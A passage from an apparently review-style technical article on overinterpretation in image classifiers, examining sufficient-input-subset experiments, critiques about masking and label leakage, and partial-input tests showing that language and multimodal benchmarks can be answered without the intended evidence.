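The ImageNet experiments used the faster search and a threshold of 90%. Inception v3, a widely used network, needed an average of 9.14% of the image. The share varied widely between classes, from 1.1% for bearskin hats and 1.3% for bath towels to 40% for English foxhounds. Many of the selected pixels lay near the borders, and in pictures of street signs and traffic lights they included patches of sky.

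The ImageNet result was weaker for a second network, ResNet-50. When the researchers kept only the best 10% of the pixels in each image, its accuracy fell from 76.1% to 45.1%, while Inception v3's fell only from 77.2% to 73.9%. ResNet-50 may depend on more of the image, or the approximate search may work less well on it. The researchers also ran the search on a vision transformer, a newer type of network, but they show only one example, which is little evidence either way.

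### Whether people can recognize the subsets

Small subsets count as overinterpretation only if people can't recognize anything relevant in them. Carter and colleagues tested whether people could, using four volunteers and 100 CIFAR-10 images, ten from each class, all of which their networks had classified correctly with at least 99% confidence. Backward selection determined which pixels to show. The volunteers saw each image with 5%, then 30%, then 50% of its pixels visible, and chose one of the ten classes each time.

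| Pixels visible | Average human accuracy |
|---|---|
| 5% | 19.2% |
| 30% | 40.0% |
| 50% | 68.2% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10, and people score about 94% on complete images. The volunteers may have beaten chance on the smallest subsets because of colour, since blue suggests an aeroplane, a ship or a bird. The networks classified nearly all of these subsets correctly.

Four people are enough to establish a difference of this size on these images, but the reason they failed is less clear. They misclassified almost a third of the images even with half of the pixels visible, which suggests that people struggle to read scattered pixels on a blank background, whatever the pixels depict. Specks from the wing of an aeroplane would probably be as unrecognizable as specks from the sky behind it. So the test supports the claim that people can't read the subsets, but it doesn't establish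 that the pixels lie off the object. A further test could show people a connected patch of the object with the same number of pixels.

### The objection to masking

A CIFAR-10 image with 95% of its pixels masked is mostly a flat colour, unlike anything in the training set. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, argue that a model's response to such inputs depends partly on arbitrary factors, such as its random initial weights. In their example, a language model learns to judge the sentiment of single words. Masking the word leaves only a placeholder that never occurred in the training data, so nothing in that data determined the model's answer. They call an explanation based on that answer "socially misaligned" because people expect it to describe what the model learned.

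They tested the idea by training language models on ordinary text together with copies that had 50% to 95% of the words masked, then looking for small sets of words that kept each model confident. The clearest change was on SNLI, a benchmark in which the model judges how one sentence bears on another. Given the best sets from a random search, ordinary models were about 1.5 points more confident than on the full text, while models trained with masked text were 15.4 points less confident. This measure changed little on the other datasets, so unfamiliar inputs only sometimes make small subsets look more sufficient than they otherwise would.

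This objection may explain why a second ResNet18 misclassified most of the subsets taken from the first. Carter and colleagues attribute the misclassifications to the many different predictive patterns in the data. If Hase and colleagues are right, each network may instead react in its own accidental way to images that are mostly blank.

Carter and colleagues partly answer this objection with their choice of masking value. The average pixel value should be the least informative one, and in the 2018 paper they found that replacing features with values drawn from other examples changed the predictions by about the same amount. Their main reply is that new networks trained only on the subsets classify test subsets almost as accurately as ordinary networks classify full images. If that result holds up, the pixels in the subsets contain real information about the class, but it doesn't show how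 much the original network used them when given the whole image.

A subset of the input is sufficient only relative to the masking values that fill the rest, and the choice of those values can matter more than the 2018 comparison suggests. Bassan and colleagues ran the SIS procedure on a network for handwritten digits and then changed the values that filled the rest of the image. The network kept its prediction for 90.7% of the images with random values, but for only 46.1% with zeros.

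One remedy is to train a network to produce a sufficient subset along with its answer. During training, the network processes each image again with everything outside the chosen subset replaced, and it is penalized if its answer changes or if the subset is large. Its training data therefore includes masked images. On the digits, the subsets averaged 0.65% of the image when random values filled the rest and 23.7% when zeros did. A network trained on altered images can therefore still have small sufficient subsets, though their size depends heavily on how the images are altered. Because the method produces a different network, it can't be used to find what an existing network relies on.

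### Where the pixels are

The locations of the pixels are less reliable than their number. In the first results for ResNet20 on CIFAR-10, the chosen pixels clustered along the bottom border. Carter and colleagues suspected that this was an artifact of how the program breaks ties when masking any of several pixels would leave the model equally confident. If it always breaks ties in the same order, pixels in one part of the image will stay unmasked longest.

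To check, they added a tiny amount of random noise to the network's outputs to break ties at random. On 1,000 test images, the chosen pixels moved from the bottom border towards the centre. The worked example has the same weakness. If τ is 0.96 instead of 0.9, b alone is no longer enough, and the procedure returns either {b, o} or {b, p}, depending only on how it breaks the tie.

The choice of algorithm also affects where the subsets fall. When Batched Gradient SIS was run on CIFAR-10, masking one pixel at a time, the subsets concentrated at the edges of the images, unlike those from the original search. This weakens the finding about ImageNet borders, which came from the same gradient method. Some of the concentration there may arise because the method tends to select certain subsets over others that would have served equally well.

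Carter and colleagues reply that running the network on each subset confirms that the subset is sufficient. Different searches find different subsets, but each map of locations accurately shows sufficient pixels. They add that overinterpretation doesn't depend on the search algorithm, because both searches return subsets that people can't interpret.

The reply is right about sufficiency. But Carter and colleagues also conclude from the ImageNet map that the network "relies heavily on image backgrounds", which is a claim about what the network uses in ordinary images. In the worked example, {b} is a valid subset, yet masking b hardly affects the confidence. Swapping the backgrounds, as in the ImageNet-9 experiments described earlier, is a better test of reliance on them because the object remains visible.

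### Subset size and mistakes

Carter and colleagues found that, in all three of their CIFAR-10 network designs, misclassified images had smaller subsets on average than correctly classified ones at every confidence threshold. The same was true of the corrupted images in CIFAR-10-C. This is consistent with small subsets being a sign of poor evidence. Lower confidence can't explain the difference, because the networks were less confident about their mistakes, which should have made those subsets larger. The researchers concluded that overinterpretation may contribute to real errors.

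Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025), in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, found the opposite. They used ReX on 15 ImageNet models and 500 labelled images. In every model, the set of pixels was larger on average for wrong answers than for right ones. Results for one model of each type are below.

| Model | Right answers | Wrong answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 23.1% | 27.1% | 80.0% |
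| ResNet152-D | 13.0% | 15.5% | 82.8% |
| ViT Large | 9.8% | 11.1% | 90.0% |
| ConvNeXt-V2 Large | 7.5% | 12.2% | 88.0% |
| EVA Giant | 5.2% | 6.5% | 89.4% |

After allowing for differences between models, they estimated that a model needed 2.6 percentage points more of the image for a wrong answer than for a right one (standard error 0.4). They describe the effect as small, and each model made only about 50 to 100 mistakes, but a consistent difference across 15 models is unlikely to be due to chance.

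Carter and colleagues included only images that the network classified with confidence of at least τ, and required the subset to reach τ as well. Kelly and colleagues included every image and required only that the original label remain the top prediction. Their mistakes therefore include many in which several classes have similar probabilities, and the network may need more of the image to rank one class first. At high values of τ, the CIFAR-10 comparison excludes such cases and includes only confident mistakes, which a few misleading pixels might be enough to cause.

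The searches also work differently. ReX covers large blocks of the image, divides the influential ones into smaller blocks and repeats this from many starting divisions. It then adds pixels in order of estimated influence until the label returns. This should favour connected regions, whereas backward selection can pick isolated pixels from anywhere. The difference seems to have a large effect on the size of the sets. On different images, ReX needed an average of 23.9% of the image to preserve Inception v3's label, while Batched Gradient SIS needed 9.14% to reach 90% confidence, a stricter requirement that should have produced larger sets.

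The datasets may matter as well. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, while ImageNet has 1,000, many of them similar. Some ImageNet labels are also wrong or debatable. In one example from the ImageNet study, the official label was "home theater" and two models answered "television". Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that such labels could affect their comparison of right and wrong answers. The masking value is a less likely explanation, because both studies set masked pixels to zero after standardizing the image, which is close to an average colour.

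The two groups also disagree about what a small subset means. For Carter and colleagues, a network that needs more pixels presumably overinterprets less, though they compare images within one network and avoid ranking different networks this way. Kelly and colleagues suggest that very small sets may indicate overfitting in large models. But EVA Giant, which had some of the smallest sets, was more than nine percentage points more accurate than Inception v3 on images held out from training, so overfitting in the usual sense is a poor explanation. Kelly and colleagues also offer a more favourable explanation, that a model with small sets handles masked images better. A small subset could therefore mean that the model relies on meaningless evidence, or simply that it tolerates missing pixels. Running both searches on the same networks and images, with the same threshold, would at least show how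 much of the disagreement comes from the search method.

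## Checking whether the small subsets are real patterns in the data

A network that is 99% confident in a class when shown only a few pixels may be overconfident on mostly blank images. Calibration doesn't rule this out, because it adjusts confidence on ordinary images. Carter and colleagues therefore trained new networks on those pixels alone to find out whether the pixels predict the class.

### The retraining experiment

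On CIFAR-10, the researchers used one network of each design to rank the pixels of every training and test image by backward selection. They kept the top 5% of each image, about 51 of its 1,024 pixels, and masked the rest. They then trained five new networks on the masked training images, with the correct labels, and scored them on test images masked in the same way. If the kept pixels were useful only to the network that selected them, the new networks should score little better than the 10% expected from guessing. For comparison, the researchers trained other networks on a random 5% of each image's pixels.

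| Network | Full images | Selected 5% | Random 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.52% | 92.49% | 50.25% |
| ResNet18 | 95.17% | 94.96% | 51.27% |
| VGG16 | 93.69% | 92.60% | 53.66% |

The new networks, given 5% of the pixels, came within about one percentage point of the accuracy on full images. Carter and colleagues concluded that the subsets are "valid statistical signals" that carry over from training images to test images.

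They repeated the experiment on ImageNet with 10% of the pixels, chosen by the faster gradient search. In the table below, top-1 accuracy is ordinary accuracy, and top-5 accuracy is the share of images whose correct class is among the network's five most probable.

| Network | Measure | Full images | Selected 10% | Random 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | Top-1 | 77.2% | 71.4% | 64.5% |
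| Inception v3 | Top-5 | 93.5% | 83.7% | 85.4% |
| ResNet-50 | Top-1 | 76.1% | 65.7% | 55.7% |
| ResNet-50 | Top-5 | 92.9% | 80.5% | 79.1% |

The random subsets show why it was necessary to train new networks. An Inception v3 trained on full images classified fewer than 1% of them correctly, but the same design reached 64.5% after training on such subsets, so they contained information about the images' classes that the original network couldn't use.

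Hooker and colleagues had introduced this kind of retraining in 2019 as ROAR (remove and retrain), a way to compare methods that rank pixels by importance. ROAR removes the pixels that a method ranks highest, trains a new network on the rest and measures how far accuracy falls. Because the new network is trained on masked images, the fall can't be due to the images being unfamiliar. Carter and colleagues kept the highest-ranked pixels instead of removing them, but their experiment has the same advantage, as well as a weakness that later researchers found in ROAR.

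### How a choice of pixels can reveal the label

Suppose a program has a patient's full medical record and must pick one fact that explains whether the patient has pneumonia or a cold. It picks the patient's height if pneumonia is more likely and the patient's hair colour otherwise. Anyone who knows this rule can tell which diagnosis is more likely from the fact the program picked, although neither height nor hair colour has anything to do with pneumonia. *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) uses this example to introduce encoding. By its definition, a selection of features encodes the label if knowing that the method chose them changes the probability of the label, even for someone who already knows their values.

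*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) showed that this happens in practice with L2X, a method that trains two networks together. The first network receives the whole input and selects a few features, and the second predicts the label from those features alone. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, L2X reached 96.0% accuracy with a single pixel per image. One pixel gives very little information about which digit it came from, but the first network had already classified the digit and encoded its answer in the position of the pixel it selected.

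There are about 2^288 ways to choose 51 pixels out of 1,024, so the choice of pixels can carry far more information than is needed to name one of ten classes.

Backward selection doesn't train a second network on its choices, so nothing pushes it to develop a code. But a code can also arise by accident. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) applied standard pixel-ranking methods, none of which trains a partner network, to CIFAR-10. They then trained a ResNet18 on the masks alone, which show where the important pixels are but not their colours. For one method, this network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on full images.

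Their analysis shows how this affects retraining. Let C be the class, M the mask and x′ the image after masking. If a network can tell from x′ which pixels are missing, then

I(C; x′) = I(C; M) + I(C; x′ | M),

where I, the mutual information, measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The accuracy of a retrained network depends on the total on the left. The first term on the right is what the mask reveals by itself, and the second is what the pixel values add. Rong and colleagues found that a small network could identify the masked pixels almost perfectly when the filler was the average colour, which is also the filler that Carter and colleagues used.

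Some of the information in a mask may be legitimate, since a mask that follows the outline of a horse shows the horse's shape. Shape information is a less convincing explanation for the subsets from backward selection, because the volunteers could also see where the visible pixels were and still recognized only 19% of the images.

The values of the kept pixels can also encode the network's prediction. Suppose a network happens to respond to two blue specks with "ship", although such specks are equally common in pictures of every class. When it ranks the pixels of a picture it classifies as a ship, it will tend to keep two blue specks, while in a picture it classifies as a frog it will keep other pixels. Blue specks then predict ships in both the training and test subsets, because the same network selected the pixels for both. A new network trained on these subsets can learn this rule and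 score well on the test, so retraining can't rule out overconfidence in the original network, as it was meant to do.

### What the choice can and cannot add

Carter and colleagues ranked the pixels by their effect on the class that the network predicted, rather than on the correct class, so that the selection couldn't leak information about the correct class when the network was wrong.

A proof in *Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) supports this choice. Features selected using the true label can predict that label better than the whole input can. On average, this can't happen if the method selects features using only the input and predictions made from it.

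However, the precaution doesn't stop information about the rest of the image from passing into the subset. The same paper proves that a selection based on the predicted class can make that class look more probable than the whole input does, by leaving out evidence for other classes. In one of the paper's examples, omitting "denies" from the phrase "denies chest pain" in a hospital note could raise a patient's apparent chance of readmission from 55% to 80%, even though every remaining word comes from the original note.

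### Signs of encoding in the published tables

If the subsets encode the selecting network's predictions, new networks trained on them should have roughly the selecting network's accuracy, whatever their own design. The supplement to the overinterpretation paper lets us check this, because Carter and colleagues also trained networks of each design on subsets chosen by the other two. Each row of the table below shows the results for subsets chosen by one network.

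| Network that chose the pixels | Its own accuracy on them | New ResNet20 | New ResNet18 | New VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.48% | 92.49% | 92.53% | 92.47% |
| ResNet18 | 94.76% | 94.88% | 94.96% | 94.88% |
| VGG16 | 93.27% | 92.05% | 92.57% | 92.60% |
| None (full images) | – | 92.52% | 95.17% | 93.69% |

Accuracy on the subsets depends mainly on which network was used to select the pixels, and hardly at all on which network was trained on them. ResNet18 is 2.65 points more accurate than ResNet20 on full images, but the difference almost disappears when both are trained on the same set of subsets. A ResNet20 trained on subsets from a ResNet18 scored 94.88%, which is 2.36 points higher than a ResNet20 trained on full images. A ResNet18 trained on subsets from a ResNet20 scored lower than one trained on full images by about the same amount.

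The full images also contain the 51 pixels, so those pixels alone can't explain the extra 2.36 points. The gain must come from the selection of those pixels, which depends on a network with about 40 times as many parameters.

The new networks' accuracy also varied very little between training runs. Across five runs, the ResNet20s trained on ResNet18's subsets had a standard deviation of 0.03 points, or three test images out of 10,000. On full images, it was 0.09 points for ResNet20 and 0.21 for ResNet18. We would expect such small variation if every run had learned to reproduce the same predictions, including the same mistakes. The results for VGG16's subsets fit this explanation less well, because the new networks fell 0.7 to 1.2 points short of VGG16's accuracy and varied more.

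The pattern also appears on CIFAR-10.1, the newer test set. The ResNet20, ResNet18 and VGG16 networks that selected the subsets scored 82.8%, 89.4% and 86.5% on their own subsets of those images, and new networks of the same designs scored 82.6%, 89.5% and 85.6%.

Carter and colleagues predicted that networks of one design could learn from subsets chosen by another, and took the success of all six combinations as evidence that the subsets contain no "model-specific features". But a code would transfer between designs just as well, because any sufficiently flexible network can learn it. Networks trained on full images, which had no chance to learn a code, did badly on the ResNet18's subsets. A ResNet20 scored 29.2% and a VGG16 27.5%, similar to the second ResNet18 mentioned earlier. These low scores are weak evidence of a code by themselves, since networks trained on full images also fail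 on random subsets that do contain information.

The encoding argument against the CIFAR-10 result is an inference from these tables. Nobody seems to have published it as a criticism of this experiment, or to have answered it. The closest work is Rong and colleagues' finding about masks on the same dataset.

The results in the tables may also arise simply because a stronger network is better at finding informative pixels and discarding distracting ones. To separate the two explanations, someone could check which images the new networks get wrong. The ResNet18 that selected the pixels misclassified about 500 of its own test subsets. If a new ResNet20 gives the same wrong answer on nearly all of them, it has learned to reproduce the ResNet18's predictions. If it makes mostly different mistakes, the pixels probably contain independent evidence about the class.

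### Evidence against a pure code

The choice of pixels in the random subsets can't encode the class, because it doesn't depend on the image. Networks trained on these subsets still scored 50% to 54% on CIFAR-10, about five times the accuracy of guessing, so a few scattered pixels must carry information about the class.

The networks trained on selected pixels also did well with standard data augmentation, which randomly shifts and mirrors the images. ResNet18's accuracy fell only from 94.96% to 94.51%. Augmentation should reduce accuracy more if the networks relied on a code based on exact positions, like the single pixel on MNIST. The result doesn't rule out a code based on colours or small groups of pixels, which a shift leaves intact.

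Carter and colleagues also tested some of the new networks on full images. A full image includes all the pixels selected using the first network, but they aren't marked. The table shows accuracy after training with shifts and mirroring.

| Network | Trained on selected 5% | Trained on random 5% |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 10.9% | 37.1% |
| ResNet18 | 11.8% | 21.0% |
| VGG16 | 14.3% | 27.6% |

This result favours encoding, since the networks trained on selected pixels did little better than guessing. However, Carter and colleagues point out that full images are very unfamiliar to networks trained on 5% of the pixels. The comparison was also inconsistent without shifts and mirroring, when a VGG16 trained on selected pixels scored 41.6% on full images and one trained on random pixels scored 25.7%.

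The ImageNet results fit the encoding explanation less well than the CIFAR-10 results. On ImageNet, the new networks fell short of the selecting networks' accuracy on full images by about 6 points for Inception v3 and 10 for ResNet-50. A code for 1,000 classes may be harder to learn, or the gradient search may produce a less consistent one. Random pixels also gave much higher accuracy on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, which leaves less accuracy for a code to explain. For Inception v3, choosing the pixels rather than taking them at random added only about 7 points to top-1 accuracy. A random tenth of its input image has as many pixels as a 94 × 94 thumbnail, in which a person could often recognize the object.

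The top-5 results still suggest some leakage. Inception v3 had better top-1 accuracy on selected pixels than on random ones, but worse top-5 accuracy. If the selection keeps evidence for the predicted class and drops evidence for the others, then when that prediction is wrong, the remaining pixels contain little evidence for the correct class.

The published accuracies are consistent with this. When a new Inception v3's first prediction was wrong, the correct class was among its next four predictions 43% of the time with selected pixels and 59% with random ones. For ResNet-50, the shares were 43% and 53%. This is also an inference from the published accuracies. The random-pixel networks made more first-prediction mistakes, some of them probably on easier images, which could explain part of the difference.

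### Tests that prevent leakage

Jethani and colleagues (2021) proposed a control called EVAL-X. It trains a new network on random subsets of the features, keeping each feature with probability one half regardless of the input. The network learns how the values of any set of features relate to the label, but it is never trained on the selections being tested, so it can't learn to infer the label from which features were selected. The researchers then use this network to classify each input from its selected features.

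On MNIST, the accuracy of L2X's single pixels fell from 96.0% to 11.4%, about the level of guessing. Jethani and colleagues also designed REAL-X, a selection method whose second network learns only from random subsets. Its accuracy fell much less, from 93.8% to 86.7%. On chest X-rays, two radiologists ranked the regions chosen by four methods according to whether they were sufficient to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and L2X came last with 3.57.

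Carter and colleagues had already trained networks that could serve as a similar control. These networks were trained on random subsets of 5% of the pixels and never on the selected ones, but the published tables don't give their accuracy on the selected pixels. Accuracy near 95% would be strong evidence that the pixel values predict the class. Accuracy near 10% would suggest that the choice of pixels encodes the class, but less conclusively, because selected pixels may form clusters that rarely occur in random subsets. An evaluator trained in the standard way, with half of the pixels visible, would be less suitable because it would almost never have seen an image with only 5% visible.

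But a good score under EVAL-X doesn't prove that there is no encoding. Puli and colleagues show why with three fair coins, a, b and c. If c lands heads, the label matches a 90% of the time, and if c lands tails, it matches b 90% of the time. Suppose a method reveals a when c is heads and b when c is tails. Someone who knows this rule can be 90% sure that the label matches the revealed coin. EVAL-X uses only the coin's value and ignores why the method revealed it, so it gives the matching label a probability of 70%. In the version that Puli and colleagues analyse, a method's score depends on how probable EVAL-X makes the correct label. A method that always reveals c encodes nothing but leaves both labels at 50%, so it scores lower than the encoding method.

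*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) found a similar problem with film reviews. It selected words and word fragments by how strongly they were associated with the label a model had predicted, using no other information from the model. These selections encoded the prediction by design, yet EVAL-X failed to flag them at lengths from 10 to 100 fragments. Puli and colleagues developed a stricter score, STRIPE-X, and proved that it ranks every non-encoding selection above every encoding one.

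Another approach is to hide the mask. Rong and colleagues fill each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, which makes it harder for a network to tell which pixels are original. Their evaluation method, ROAD, uses this filling and tests the original network without retraining it. Researchers still use ROAD, for instance in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026). Filling reduces leakage through the mask, but it wouldn't stop leakage through the values, as with the blue specks.

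The most thorough remedy is to choose the pixels with a method that can't leak information. *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand, 2024) proved that a selection is free of leakage exactly when its probability depends only on the values of the selected features. Backward selection doesn't meet this condition, because it starts from the full image and every pixel can influence which others it keeps.

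Their alternative, sequential unmasking without reversion (SUWR), starts with every feature hidden. It chooses the first features without any information about the input, so the selection probabilities are the same for every image. Based on their values, it then either stops or reveals more features, and it can't hide a feature again. Hidden values never affect a decision, so the final selection can't carry any information about the hidden features beyond what the visible values already provide.

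If SUWR reached 95% accuracy using 51 pixels per CIFAR-10 image, and people couldn't recognize anything in those pixels, that would show that the dataset contains meaningless but highly predictive patterns. We still wouldn't know whether an existing network relies on them, because SUWR trains its own selector and predictor.

### What remains of the claim

The random subsets show that about 51 scattered pixels contain enough information to classify roughly half of the CIFAR-10 test images, but not that this information is meaningless to people. A random 5% of an image has about as many pixels as a 7 × 7 thumbnail, and some of them come from the object, so a network may be using the object's colour and rough layout. The volunteers saw only selected pixels, and nobody tested whether people could learn to classify random ones.

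The selected subsets raise accuracy from about 51% to 95%, but the experiment can't show how much of that increase comes from the pixels' values and how much from the way the first network chose them. No one has yet run a control such as EVAL-X on these subsets, so it is unproven that they are valid patterns in the data that support anything close to 95% accuracy.

Whether the small subsets are real patterns matters for the contrast with overfitting, because a held-out test fails to reveal reliance on a meaningless pattern only if that pattern also predicts the label in the test data. The evidence that cues can do this is much stronger for recognizable cues, such as backgrounds and hospitals, than for unrecognizable ones.

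## Removing the evidence a benchmark is meant to test

Many benchmarks for language and multimodal models (models that take images or video as well as text) split each example into separate parts, such as a picture and a question about it. An investigator can therefore look for unintended cues without searching through pixels. In a partial-input test, the investigator removes from every example the part that the task is meant to require, then checks how much of the score remains. If the model still does much better than guessing, something in the rest of the input predicts the answer.

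In these tests, the investigator removes the same piece every time, so the choice of what to keep can't reveal the label, whereas it could when a network selected the pixels. The researchers who run these tests don't call their results overinterpretation, and many of the cues they have identified are words or question-writing habits that anyone can recognize. The results resemble overinterpretation because a model can score well on held-out data without the intended evidence.

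### Hypothesis-only tests

The best-known early examples come from natural language inference. A model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. This should be impossible without the premise. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) trained a network on the hypotheses alone and tested it on ten datasets. On SNLI, a large and popular dataset, the network scored 69.0%, compared with 34.3% for always giving the most common label. The best models that read both sentences scored about 89% at the time.

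The hypothesis-only network did better than always guessing the most common label on six of the ten datasets. On one of them it scored 86.6%, while the best published result for models that were also given the premise was 80.6%.

To build SNLI, researchers showed workers a photo caption and asked them to write one hypothesis for each label. A worker who has to write thousands of false sentences about pictures may reuse the same few words. Poliak and colleagues looked for words that give away the label by calculating what share of the hypotheses containing each word had a given label. Workers' habits appear in both the training and test sentences, so learning them raises a model's held-out accuracy.

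Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, describe the procedure in four steps. The investigator chooses which part of the input to keep, cuts every training and test example to that part, trains a new model from scratch on the reduced training set and scores it on the reduced test set. As with retraining on selected pixels, the model has therefore been trained on the same kind of reduced input it is tested on. Many recent studies skip the training and give an existing model the question without its image.

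### Questions about missing images

In *Mirage* (March 2026), Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues removed the images from six benchmarks of questions about medical images, university subjects and videos. They kept the prompts unchanged, including any instruction to rely on the image. They tested four of the leading models of the time, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of the accuracy they had with images.

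That ratio needs some care to interpret because it includes correct guesses. One of the six benchmarks has only yes-or-no questions. A model that scored 75% on it with images and guessed at random without them would keep 67% of its accuracy, even if the text contained no cues.

Guessing doesn't explain all of the accuracy that remains without images. On MedXpertQA-MM, whose medical questions have five options, GPT-5.1 scored 65.5% with images and 43.9% without. Random guessing would score 20%, so the model kept about half of its advantage over guessing. The paper's counts for three of the models on three of the benchmarks also give lower ratios than the headline figure, from 47% to 75%, perhaps because they come from a separate run.

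Asadi and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-3B, a text-only model with about 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 questions and answers from the public training set of ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark. On the benchmark's held-out test, it beat all the leading multimodal models they compared it with, and it beat the radiologists by more than 10% on average.

By the usual check, this model hadn't overfitted. A hospital that chose the model with the highest held-out score would have chosen this one, even though it can't see X-rays. Leaked answers probably don't explain its score, because the base model came out about nine months before the benchmark. It must have learned patterns in the wording of the questions and options that predicted the answers in both the training and test sets. Asadi and colleagues don't identify these patterns.

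The comparison is somewhat uneven because the text-only model had been trained on 100,000 questions of the same kind, while the other models and the radiologists had not. The result therefore shows how much a model can infer from the benchmark's text after such training, but it provides little evidence about how the multimodal models reached their answers.

### Why asking for a guess understates the problem

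Benchmark designers often screen their questions by telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this with leaving the image out without telling the model. GPT-5.1 did worse on all three benchmarks when told to guess. On MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of university subjects, it did worse with the instruction in 23 subjects, better in 5 and equally well in 2. A designer who screened questions by asking the model to guess would therefore keep some that the same model can answer without the image.

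They suggest that a model reasons cautiously from the text when told to guess, but also uses hidden patterns in the benchmark when it assumes an image exists. The experiment doesn't establish this mechanism, because the two prompts differed in more than one way: the instruction to guess also required the model to write down its reason. Whatever the mechanism, a score without images is a lower limit on the accuracy a model can reach from the text alone, and a different prompt or a better model may raise it.

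Reading the model's explanation doesn't help much either. In a separate test with 200 questions and no images, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. One gave a car's number plate without having been shown a photograph.

### Patterns, prior knowledge and leaked answers

A model can answer correctly without the image for at least three reasons. The benchmark may have patterns that a model can learn from other questions, such as one answer being correct more often than the rest. General knowledge may be enough, as with a question about the height of a refrigerator. Or the model may have memorized the test question and its answer. A single score measured without images combines the effects of all three.

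The Test-set Stress-Test, which Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* and revised in 2026, isolates the first. It works as follows:

1. Divide the test questions at random into five equal parts.
2. Take a text-only model, Qwen2-7B in their experiments, and score it on every question as it stands.
3. Train a copy of it on the questions, options and answers in four of the parts, without images, and score it on the fifth.
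4. Repeat until each part has been the fifth once, and average the scores.
5. Subtract the score from step 2.

Each copy is scored only on questions it didn't train on, so memorizing individual answers can't raise the result. Any gain has to come from something the questions have in common. The scores below are the average probability the model gave to the correct option, with partial credit for close numerical answers.

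| Benchmark | Before training | After training | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 |
| Video-MME | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

VSI-Bench contains questions about the layout of rooms shown in videos. Most of the questions are generated from templates, and counting the answers reveals patterns. More than half of the counting questions have the answer "2". In CV-Bench, which also uses templates, books were the closer of two objects in 60 of the 64 questions that mentioned them, and a bookcase was the closer object in none of the 42 questions that mentioned one.

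Training produced almost no gain on MMMU, the university-level benchmark from which MMMU-Pro was derived. Yet GPT-4o correctly answered 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions without the images, even with refusals counted as wrong. Seeing this difference requires both the score before training and the gain from training. On MMStar, whose designers selected questions that need the image, Qwen2-7B scored about as low before training as it did on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions. Training added 13.6 points on the VSI-Bench questions but only 5.4 on MMStar.

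Brown and colleagues attribute the blind success on MMMU mostly to knowledge from the model's original training, and note that blind scores there rise with the size of the language model. But larger models also memorize more, so this evidence doesn't rule out leaked answers. The subtraction can't separate knowledge from memorized answers, because both raise the score measured before the extra training. Newly written questions on the same subjects could separate them, as in the contamination tests described earlier.

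The gains also depend on some technical choices. Measured by plain accuracy, the gain on MMMU was 5.4 points instead of −0.7. CV-Bench's gain varied from about 13 to 18 points between runs. The VSI-Bench gain was steadier, and fell only to 17.0 points when all questions about one room had to stay in the same part.

Such patterns can affect ordinary model development. Brown and colleagues trained a video model on 10,000 new questions made by applying VSI-Bench's templates to other rooms. Its score on VSI-Bench rose by 20.4 points with the video and 18.8 points without it. An engineer who looked only at the gain with video would report a large improvement in spatial reasoning, although a model could have gained nearly as much by learning which answers are common.

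### Pruning a benchmark

If some questions can be guessed without the evidence a benchmark is meant to test, the obvious repair is to delete them. Brown and colleagues wrote filters for each type of question in VSI-Bench and removed 2,768 of its 5,130 questions, including those in which an object's size was close to the average for its category. They then retested the video model they had trained.

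| Questions | With video | Without video | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of VSI-Bench | 57.1 | 44.7 | 12.4 |
| After pruning | 48.7 | 32.0 | 16.7 |

Removing questions that are easy to answer blind will lower the blind score, so the difference between the two scores is more informative. As a control, the researchers removed the same number of questions at random, which left the average difference at 12.4 points, so the wider difference after pruning came from which questions they removed. Automated pruning within each question type widened the difference to between 14.1 and 14.7 points.

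On MMMU, where the test had shown little for a text-only model to learn, they removed the 100 questions on which training had helped that model most. Another model's difference rose from 6.7 to 7.5 points, well within the range that random removals produced. We'd expect this if there were few patterns to remove. But it is a weak check, because the same model's difference hardly changed on the pruned VSI-Bench either.

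Pruning made VSI-Bench cleaner, but training on template questions still raised the model's blind score on it by 11.7 points. The filters also removed 85.7% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2.3% of the easy ones, so the pruned benchmark measures a different mix of skills.

Asadi and colleagues pruned more aggressively, removing every question that any of three models had answered correctly without images. This eliminated 74% to 77% of the questions in each of three benchmarks. They did not compare the results with removing questions at random. Lucky guesses alone would eliminate many questions, because if three models guessed independently on five-option questions, at least one would be right 49% of the time.

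This method also leaves a set of questions on which the models' first guesses are known to be wrong. On the pruned version of MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark with up to five options per question, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% with images, which is worse than random guessing. A model that can't read an image and falls back on its usual guess will now always answer incorrectly. Asadi and colleagues warn against treating these accuracies as absolute and recommend using them only to compare the models used in the pruning.

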